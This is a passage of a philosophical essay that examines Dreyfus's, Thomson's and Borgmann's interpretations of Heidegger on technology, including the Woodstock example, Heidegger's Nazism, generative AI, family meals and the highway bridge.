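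Dreyfus bases his objection on the wording of Heidegger's 1955 speech. Heidegger says that releasement and "openness to the mystery" (a readiness for the meaning hidden in technology) give people "the possibility" of living in the world in a totally different way. He immediately adds that they offer a vision of a new rootedness that might "someday" replace the old one. Dreyfus infers that releasement is "a kind of holding pattern" until a new understanding of being arrives. It protects people from distortion, but it cannot give them a home in nature, a sense of place, or shared differences such as those between noble and ignoble or mature and immature.

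This is a convincing reading of Heidegger. In the *Memorial Address* he asks whether "a new ground and foundation" might be granted to man even in the atomic age, which would be an odd question if releasement were already enough. But "holding pattern" makes the wait sound too restful, since Heidegger says that meditative thinking, once awake, "must be at work unceasingly and on every last occasion".

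Heidegger wanted more than releasement, but that does not show that anyone needs more. A person who follows the relaxed reading can care about friends, justice and efficiency, and judge between them as cases come up. Dreyfus would ask where such a person gets ends other than efficiency, and whether they could hold on to those ends against efficiency without support from anyone else. These are fair questions, but they also apply to his own position, because people in a holding pattern must live by the ends they already have.

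### Only a god can save us

Heidegger said "Only a god can save us" in an interview that *Der Spiegel* published in 1976, a few days after his death. Dreyfus takes the god to be an object, person or event that would ground a new cultural paradigm, or understanding of reality, rather than a supernatural being. He also proposes "only another god can save us" as an equally possible translation. This suits his history of successive paradigms but strains the German, where *nur noch* normally goes together and means that only a god is left to help.

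Heidegger complained, in a passage Dreyfus quotes in the 1993 essay, that no god any longer gathers people and things "visibly and unequivocally". He did not deny that individuals and churches still had a relationship with God.

Dreyfus thinks the material for a new paradigm lies in marginal practices, among them friendship, long hikes through wild country and sharing a bottle of local wine. They are marginal because they are not efficient, and he connects them with Heidegger's phrase about the saving power of insignificant things. For Dreyfus, the greatest danger is that people may take them up for health or productivity, because even these exceptions to efficiency would then become resources. Protecting each practice separately would not be enough, because separate practices do not give people a shared sense of what matters. A new god would bring them together, make them central and make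 efficiency marginal.

Many people would put their friends near the centre of their lives, well ahead of efficiency, so it is strange for Dreyfus to call friendship "marginal". It may be marginal in institutions, for example in company reports and government budgets. But if most people already care more about their friends than about optimising anything, the technological understanding of being has a weaker hold on them than Dreyfus thinks, and they may have less need of a god.

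Nobody can produce a new god on purpose. Dreyfus compares trying to do so to a crash programme like the moon flight, and such an effort would itself be a triumph of technological organisation. A new paradigm would surprise even the people who took part in it.

### Woodstock

Dreyfus's example of a near miss is the Woodstock music festival of 1969. Bob Dylan and the Beatles had already given many people a new sense of what mattered, and at the festival, Dreyfus says, people lived in that understanding for a few days. Order, sobriety and efficient control became less important than dancing, ecstasy and the enjoyment of nature, along with neglected Christian concerns such as peace and love of one's neighbour. The festival did not reject technology, but its amplifiers served the music, as releasement would require.

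Dreyfus writes that Woodstock could have become a paradigm only if enough people had found in it what they most cared about and recognised that the others had found the same. The second condition is why a festival might succeed where a record collection could not, since people at a festival can see one another respond.

Dreyfus explains Woodstock's failure in two ways. In 1995 he says that what the festival-goers cared about was not "broad and deep enough" to resist technology or support a whole culture. In 1993 he is more guarded and says only that their concerns seem insufficient "to us who are still in the grip of the technological understanding of being". He adds that any failed paradigm is bound to "look ridiculous" by current standards. That may be true, but it leaves him no way to tell whether Woodstock was a god that nearly arrived or just an enjoyable festival. The 1993 account is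 also troubling because it says Woodstock's concerns were not "organized and total enough" and turns to Hitler on the same page.

### Heidegger and Hitler

Dreyfus connects Heidegger's Nazism to his philosophy. In the 1993 essay he says that Heidegger supported Hitler in 1933 because he thought the West had fallen into technological nihilism and took National Socialism for the new paradigm that could save it. In a 1935 lecture course Heidegger still described Russia and America as gripped by "the same dreary technological frenzy", with Germany, between them, as Europe's hope. Thomson adds that Heidegger rejected the Nazis' eugenics and hoped, vainly "and even megalomaniacally", to reshape their revolution to fit his own philosophy.

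According to Dreyfus, the same history of being then gave Heidegger grounds for a "decisive break" with National Socialism sometime between 1935 and 1938. By 1938 Heidegger saw technology as the problem of the whole West and National Socialism as its most dangerous form, a case of "total mobilization". Dreyfus calls this a Nazi term, but Solernó's notes trace it to the writer Ernst Jünger. Heidegger also came to see belief in a Führer as another example of faith in planning.

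The New York Review of Books reports that Heideggerians generally agree that Heidegger was deeply committed to Nazism in 1933–34 "and for some years thereafter", partly because it promised to stop the global onslaught of technology. His break with Nazism was less complete than Dreyfus suggests. He stayed in the party until 1945. In the interview where he said that only a god can save us, he also said that National Socialism had moved towards a satisfactory relationship with technology, but that its leaders were too limited in their thinking to achieve one.

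Dreyfus blames both Heidegger and his philosophy. Heidegger's personal mistake was to think that Hitler was such a god. But the philosophy is also dangerous in itself, because Heidegger tries to convince people that only a charismatic figure or some other renewing event can save them from contented nihilism. Dreyfus admits that this puts them at risk of committing themselves to "some demonic event or movement that promises renewal".

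Dreyfus suggests that a movement that deserves allegiance should leave room for resistance and conflicting interpretations. He takes this test from Heidegger's idea that a true work of art sets up a struggle between world and earth. Hitler fails it because he denied the truth of all conflicting views and tried to bring everything under control. Heidegger supported him anyway, no doubt because he saw some appropriate struggle in Hitler's movement, and Dreyfus concludes that there is "no interpretation-free criterion for testing a new god".

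This is too lenient on Heidegger. Courts apply standards that need interpretation, and some cases are still easy. By the summer of 1933 the Nazi regime had banned every other party, so people could see how it treated conflicting views without a subtle theory of art.

The test has more serious weaknesses. It measures openness, not justice, so a slave-owning society whose free men argue endlessly about their temple would pass. It also requires people to step back and judge a movement while they are caught up in it, yet Dreyfus wants critical reflection kept away from what matters most to them. Someone who followed that advice in 1933 would have been poorly prepared to use the test.

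A believer in rights could accept nearly everything else in the essay and insist that no new god may override them. Dreyfus leaves room for this when he says that autonomy, equality and dignity "alone" cannot save anyone. But he never says that whatever came next would have to respect them, and he accepts that people who opt for the charismatic cannot avoid the risk. The only justification for taking it is Heidegger's view that the present is the time of greatest danger, for which Heidegger admitted he had no credentials. That is not enough when other people may suffer for a mistake. Dreyfus no longer mentions Hitler in *Gaining a Free Relation*. He notes that a closed, totalitarian community can be disastrous, and ends by hoping for "some new gods" in the plural.

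### Thomson on free relations and generative AI

Thomson keeps the Gestalt switch but sees no need to wait for a god. He criticises the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer "and so many others" for treating a new understanding of being as something that may arrive in the distant future. He does not name Dreyfus here, though the criticism fits the holding pattern well. He thinks the new understanding is "already here". It began to arrive more than two centuries ago with the poet Friedrich Hölderlin, and Van Gogh and Nietzsche later carried it further.

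Thomson also describes more fully than Dreyfus what people see after the switch. In the technological age, the world looks like endless change with nothing behind it. After the switch, the same change looks full of hints of things that do not yet exist and need someone to bring them out. Heidegger said in a late seminar that enframing is "like the photographic negative" of this experience. Thomson's example is Michelangelo, who brought David out of a particular block of marble. A quarry manager might have seen the same block simply as tons of stock.

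On this account meaning has many sources, so no single god has to supply it all and nobody has a reason to stake everything on a leader. That is a large advantage over the 1993 essay. But the account gives up the shared focus that Dreyfus wanted, because readers of Hölderlin do not make up a culture. The evidence that the new age has begun is also thin, consisting mainly of a few great names from two centuries in which flexible ordering spread almost everywhere. Thomson says that such progress comes in short bursts followed by long retreats, but almost any history would fit that pattern.

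He claims more for devices than *Gaining a Free Relation* does. He argues that people can use them to resist enframing, and already do so whenever a microscope or a pair of glasses helps them see something meaningful that they would have missed. Musicians do it with synthesizers, and writers can do it with ChatGPT when they use it to examine and criticise technological ambitions. This suggests a rough criterion that Dreyfus does not provide, namely whether a device opens people to something outside their existing tastes or just serves those tastes more efficiently. The criterion works better for uses than for devices, because the same device can do both. A student might ask a chatbot for the strongest objection to her essay and then for a bedtime story with herself as the heroine.

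Thomson's treatment of cheating shows the strengths and limits of this approach. Students who see education as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work are "perfectly rational" to let AI write their essays. He thinks the problem disappears once teachers show them that education is meant to develop their own capacities. This may well work for the subjects a student loves, but the same student may still be tempted to use AI for a compulsory chemistry report that is due soon.

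Thomson's deeper worry comes from Dreyfus, who used to tell students that the danger was people becoming like computers, not computers becoming like people. Thomson imagines readers ordering stories to their own taste and settling for work about 70 per cent as good as the best human writing. That figure is his charitable guess about future systems. He had been trying out ChatGPT-4 and expected AI to stay well below the best writers, but AI has improved a lot since then. His worry would remain even if the stories were as good as anyone's, because readers would still get only what they had asked for. They would also miss what Dreyfus thought essential to acquiring a skill, which is to care about the result, fail, feel terrible and try again.

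Thomson finds many sources of meaning, mostly in great artists and thinkers. By 1997 Dreyfus was also looking for more than one source, but he and Spinosa looked in bridges and family meals.

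## Highway bridges and family meals: moving between local worlds

A family dinner can also hold people's practices together, but only for an evening, not for an epoch. Heidegger developed this idea in "The Thing" (1949) and "Building Dwelling Thinking" (1951), where he turned from the temple to a wine jug and an old stone bridge. Dreyfus and Spinosa's *Highway bridges and feasts* (1997) builds on these two essays to give devices a positive place in people's lives. A jug or a meal sets up what they call a local world, a limited context of roles, skills and moods that lasts while people are engaged with the thing.

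### The family meal and the fourfold

Heidegger wrote that a thing gathers earth and sky, divinities and mortals. This "fourfold" draws on Hölderlin's poetry, and in his example of the jug Heidegger meant much of it concretely. Dreyfus and Spinosa reinterpret each element as a feature of human practices and illustrate this with the family meal, an example they borrow from Borgmann.

| | Heidegger's wine jug | The family meal |
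|---|---|---|
| Earth | The clay, and the soil that grew the grapes | Practices that everyone takes for granted and that make the meal matter |
| Sky | The sun and rain that ripened them | The actions that fit the occasion |
| Divinities | The gods to whom people pour an offering | The sense that a good evening is a gift |
| Mortals | People who drink, and who will die | People with no fixed identity |

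In a family of this kind, being a family is the basis on which members see their options, so eating together is not itself one of the options they choose among. This basis works only while it stays in the background. A story about someone's day fits at the table, but a lecture, a private joke or a brooding silence does not. When the evening goes well, the talk seems to run by itself. People feel grateful for something they could not have brought about by trying, and they propose a toast or wish an absent friend were there.

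The fourth translation, of "mortals", is the boldest. Heidegger calls people mortals because they can die. Dreyfus and Spinosa take death to mean that no identity is final, so people must be ready to give up the one they have when their practices require another. For example, a judge has to stop being a judge when she comes home if she is to be any use as a mother at dinner. But she can be a judge again the next morning, whereas death is permanent. The translation also leaves out the soil and the rain, so only human practices surround the table. In return, it gives readers a description they can check against their own family dinners.

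Dreyfus and Spinosa test their account of shared meals against two works of fiction. In Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, political argument nearly ruins Mrs Ramsay's dinner, which succeeds only once the guests become absorbed in the food. In the film *Babette's Feast*, members of an ascetic sect arrive determined not to enjoy the meal, and they bicker until the food and wine make them forget their resolution. On this account, the occasion itself has to determine which outside concerns are relevant to it.

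Woolf also shows that such an evening can be a burden. Lily Briscoe, a painter at Mrs Ramsay's table, makes herself be nice to a sulking young man because the dinner requires it, and she resents having to. If practices matter only while they stay in the background, people will find it hard to complain about them, including the person who cooked, who at many family meals has the most reason to complain.

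Things can also gather people without anyone noticing. Someone who walks off a crowded street into a cathedral slows down and speaks more softly, perhaps while still thinking about something else. This matters for the argument about bridges because hardly anyone gives thanks for a bridge while driving over it.

### Borgmann's focal practices

Borgmann calls such things "focal", from the Latin *focus*, meaning "hearth". A focal practice is a skilled, shared activity centred on a thing, and his main examples are running and what he calls the culture of the table. His chapter "Focal Things and Practices", which Dreyfus and Wrathall reprint from his 1984 book, gives two reasons why devices cannot replace these practices.

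A device separates effort from enjoyment. A runner finds both in the same activity, whereas a driver uses up the results of past work, which paid for the car and the petrol. A device also hides its context. At a festive meal, the guests learn something about the cook from the dish and about the gardener from the vegetables. A Big Mac compresses the courses into a single object, and its social setting extends no further than the staff behind the counter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* adds that, in Borgmann's view, focal things gradually become devices as technology expands.

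Borgmann also explains why good intentions are not enough. Most people know that a walk in the rain would do them good, but if they decide each evening whether to go, they decide when they are tired and sitting in an easy chair, with a beer and the television in front of them. People therefore need a practice, a settled commitment that spares them the nightly decision.

Borgmann sees some good in devices. He grants that good running shoes help a runner, and that a Big Mac or a television programme may be just what someone needs on a given evening. He sees the danger in the overall pattern of such evenings. He even calls the turn to focal things "a kind of affirmation" of technology, because a home-cooked meal stands out more among snacks and TV dinners. Dreyfus and Spinosa understate his approval when they say he finds nothing more positive in technology than the shoes and the occasional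 burger.

Still, Borgmann denies that a device could be the centre of a life. Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* suggests otherwise, since a motorcycle is a device and Pirsig's narrator finds a discipline in caring for one. Borgmann replies that such care is getting harder, because devices are becoming more reliable and their parts too small and complex for owners to understand or repair. That is a good answer about computers, but it leaves open whether a device could gather people who only use it.

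### The interchange outside Freiburg

Dreyfus and Spinosa think that Heidegger allowed for this. In "Building Dwelling Thinking", Heidegger lists bridges that seem to come from different ages. One leads from a castle to a cathedral square, another takes carts to villages around a country town, and the last is a highway bridge that "is tied into the network of long-distance traffic" and runs at a pace calculated "for maximum yield". He says that the bridge gathers, even where people have hidden the divine presence or pushed it aside. Dreyfus and Spinosa conclude that even a thoroughly technological thing, such as a motorway interchange in the middle of nowhere, can gather the fourfold in its own way.

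In their example, someone is driving to a meeting in Freiburg on a sunny day when an interchange makes Lake Constance seem just as easy to reach. The driver takes that exit and phones the others to move the meeting there. Plenty of sky remains, since the roads lead almost anywhere. The earth remains only as the sense that having possibilities matters, whichever they are. The divinities are gone, and so is the pride people once took in a great iron railway bridge, although the driver may feel lucky to have so many options.

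The argument therefore depends on the mortals. According to Dreyfus and Spinosa, the driver can enjoy being flexible without taking flexibility for the whole of life. On holiday, the same person might choose slow back roads. The driver speeding over the interchange senses that they have "other skills for bringing out other sorts of things", and is therefore "never wholly a resource".

That conclusion requires more than having other skills, because an employee who can also cook and speak Portuguese is an even more flexible resource. The skills protect people only when they belong to practices that don't aim at flexibility. Someone cooking for her family, for example, has to answer to the people at the table and cannot swap them for a more convenient group.

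### One sentence in Heidegger

This reading has little basis in Heidegger's text. He lists the highway bridge with the other bridges and doesn't say that it fails to gather, but the sentences that follow seem to be about bridges in general. In *Gaining a Free Relation*, Dreyfus quotes the next sentence as beginning "Always and ever differently the bridge escorts" people to and fro. The 1997 essay leaves out "Always and", which makes it easier to read the sentence as being about the highway bridge alone. Both essays also cut the end of the sentence, where Heidegger says the bridge takes people to other banks. Dreyfus and Spinosa themselves point out that an interchange does not connect two banks.

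Dreyfus and Spinosa added the interchange. Heidegger's word is *Autobahnbrücke*, an ordinary bridge that carries a motorway, whereas the German for an interchange is *Autobahnkreuz*. The difference matters because a motorway bridge can still cross a feature of the landscape, such as a valley.

The philosopher David Plunkett (2024) separates technology from dwelling more sharply. In *Technology, Dwelling, and Nature as “Resource”*, he takes Heidegger to hold that modern technology's way of disclosing the world keeps people from encountering their own essence, while "dwelling" lets them do so. If that is right, the highway bridge is at best a weak example of what Heidegger's essay recommends. The passage shows that Heidegger did not exclude technological things from gathering, but the account of how a driver might benefit is Dreyfus and Spinosa's, and has to be defended without relying on him.

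### Fountain pens and word processors

They admit that the protection comes from non-technological things, and write that being gathered by these makes it possible for technological things to gather people safely. So one may ask what the interchange contributes.

Dreyfus and Spinosa argue that devices loosen fixed identities by calling on separate skills. This could leave people unable to open worlds at all, but it could also help them notice that they are already somewhat different people at dinner, at work and on the road. Dreyfus and Spinosa identify this with what Heidegger calls the saving power of technology.

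But people can notice this without technology. A medieval villager who went from the harvest to Mass and then to a wedding moved through three local worlds in a week. At most, the interchange might help someone with a very rigid idea of who they are to notice it. The interchange also gets scattered relatives to the dinner table, which is a real contribution, but Borgmann can accept that as easily as he accepts running shoes.

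Dreyfus and Spinosa's best discussion of what devices do is in a long note on writing tools. A fountain pen suits a letter to someone who will care about the handwriting, and people who write such letters tend to care about character and plans for life. A typewriter suits business records and factual reports. A word processor connected to the internet makes it easy to choose among many options and circulate draft after draft, so no version is final and several people contribute to the text. Dreyfus and Spinosa credit Borgmann with the point that devices affect which possibilities people see and so are not neutral.

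The note also shows a weakness in their position. They say that people will need real commitment to keep writing letters by hand and to insist that a word-processed paper be elegantly finished, or else one kind of tool, with one style, will replace the rest. So people can safely enjoy the word processor only if they keep up practices that it encourages them to drop. To do that, they need the kind of settled practice Borgmann recommends, which doesn't depend on how they feel each evening.

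The two views still differ mainly in how they value the time people spend with devices. Dreyfus and Spinosa say in their abstract that Borgmann is concerned with things and Heidegger with worlds, which gives people "more leeway". Suppose a girl eats with her family every night and then plays an online game for an hour. Borgmann could call the hour harmless, but he would not expect it to give her life a centre. Dreyfus and Spinosa could call the game a local world of its own, which she can enter wholeheartedly as long as she also keeps coming to dinner. Their view is more generous, and probably closer to how she would describe it. Their theory does not cover whether she will keep to an hour, which depends on her and the game.

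Borgmann knew the essay before it was published. Dreyfus gave an early version as a lecture at the University of Montana, where Borgmann taught, and Borgmann is thanked in the published text for comments on drafts. The bibliography in the University of Montana's *Albert Borgmann* includes a general "Reply to My Critics" (2000) but no title that addresses the essay by name. His 1984 chapter already suggests a reply. He wrote that judging technology case by case is inconclusive because almost every case looks fine on its own. The drive to Lake Constance also looks fine when considered alone.

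### Linked practices and brief habits

A person who moves among several worlds may look much like the shape-shifter Dreyfus and Spinosa warn against. They see two ways to go wrong. One is to schedule a day of teaching, running, cooking, clearing up and chamber music, and then spend each activity planning the next. The other is to follow whatever comes up and end up as a set of unrelated selves.

Dreyfus and Spinosa propose a life in which one practice leads naturally to the next. Borgmann had observed that "musicians recognize gardeners" and that people who make music may also run or write, or be married to someone who does. Because practices are connected in this way, a person can turn to another when age or illness ends the first. Such a person has "a sort of poly-identity", with room for a family dinner, a letter to an old friend, a concert and an evening on the internet.

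The distinction between a good life and shape-shifting is less clear than it looks. Dreyfus and Spinosa say people should move on to another local world "when the current one is becoming irrelevant". They use almost the same words in a note on hot groups, the short-lived teams that served as their example of technological life. There they compare moving from one hot group to another with Nietzsche's ideal of "brief habits", in which a person commits fully to one habit "until it becomes irrelevant and another takes over". If becoming irrelevant is the signal to leave in both cases, it cannot be what distinguishes the two.

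A better distinction would be whether people are expected to come back. The family expects the girl at dinner tomorrow, and a string quartet that has lost its viola player has to cancel, whereas members of a hot group owe one another very little once the product ships. Dreyfus and Spinosa don't develop this point, though their examples of the lifelong friend and the family depend on it. It also means that people sometimes keep up a practice after it has stopped feeling relevant, as a teenager may with family dinners.

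### Why one god would get in the way

Borgmann wanted more than many separate communities. He thought people have a deep need for a comprehensive orientation, and he hoped that a hidden centre might one day unite the scattered focal practices. Dreyfus had a similar hope in 1993, when he wrote of a new god. By 1997, he and Spinosa had rejected the idea. They argued that a glorious paradigm for everyone would outshine humbler things, and that even things that fit the paradigm would suffer, since outside concerns would decide what mattered at a family meal.

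This is a large change, and mostly a good one. It removes the worst danger in the 1993 essay, because a family dinner doesn't require a nation to follow a leader. It also drops the earlier claim that people remain in nihilism unless everyone shares one set of concerns. Differences now need to matter only locally, as the difference between warmth and sulking does at dinner. But this leaves no way to settle disputes between local worlds, for example when a motorway company wants the land where a village holds its feast.

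Dreyfus and Spinosa attribute the same change to Heidegger, but less convincingly. They rely on a 1962 seminar in which he said that thinking must free itself from the "ontological difference", the distinction between being and particular beings. They take him to mean that there is no longer a single understanding of being, only things and their worlds. He may have meant that, but it is their inference, which they introduce with "presumably". Their reading also fits awkwardly with the interview he gave four years later, in 1966, in which he said that only a god, in the singular, could save us.

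In 1997, Dreyfus and Spinosa wrote that losing a fixed identity might make it "impossible" for people to be world disclosers. When they restated the position in their 2003 article, they wrote instead that this loss might make being world disclosers "invisible" to them. The later version is easier to defend, since people who have stopped noticing an ability may notice it again. In both versions, people can have a positive relation to technology only while they keep their skills for other local worlds.

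### *All Things Shining*

Dreyfus made the idea of many gods explicit in *All Things Shining* (2011), which he wrote with his former student Sean Dorrance Kelly, a Harvard philosopher. *The shining and the shiny* (2011), an interview with Kelly in The Immanent Frame, presents the book as a proposal to return to ancient polytheism, with Homer as a guide. Dreyfus and Kelly defended the book against the historian Garry Wills in The New York Review of Books. They said its basic premise is that people are wrong to think individual free choice alone determines what matters. They were repeating the old argument against chosen values, but no longer required a single shared answer.

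Dreyfus and Kelly are more critical of devices in their book than Dreyfus and Spinosa were in the 1997 essay. Mark Coeckelbergh's *Skillful coping with and through technologies* (2018) quotes a passage in which Dreyfus and Kelly say that a driver who follows satellite navigation loses touch with landmarks, wind and stars. They write that such use "turns you into an automated device the GPS can use". In 1997, Dreyfus and Spinosa did not object to a driver zipping around a cloverleaf as long as the driver had other worlds to go to. By that standard, there is no harm in using GPS on weekdays and a paper map in the hills at weekends, but Dreyfus and Kelly make no such allowance in the passage.

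Coeckelbergh finds this pessimism at odds with Dreyfus's own account of skill. Dreyfus admired how people use hammers and doorknobs without thinking about them, and Coeckelbergh sees no reason people could not use newer tools just as skillfully. The same device can also have different effects depending on how it is used. GPS may draw a walker's attention away from the street, while another app may point out something there she had never noticed. Coeckelbergh would judge a technology by whether people who use it in a particular way become more or less skilled and engaged.

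This gives people a way to compare devices, which the 1997 essay lacks. It would not entirely satisfy Dreyfus, because a walker might become very skilled with an app that scores her routes and still treat every street as a means to a better score.

Coeckelbergh's other criticism also applies to the interchange, though he does not discuss it. He thinks Dreyfus describes the driver's skill with gears and brakes but neglects traffic, which is a social practice with its own norms. The driver outside Freiburg seems to be alone on the road. On a real slip road, other drivers have to move over or slow down to let the car in, and some drivers raise a hand in thanks. They all take this shared practice for granted, and it matters a great deal to them that it works, so the interchange has more earth than Dreyfus and Spinosa found there.
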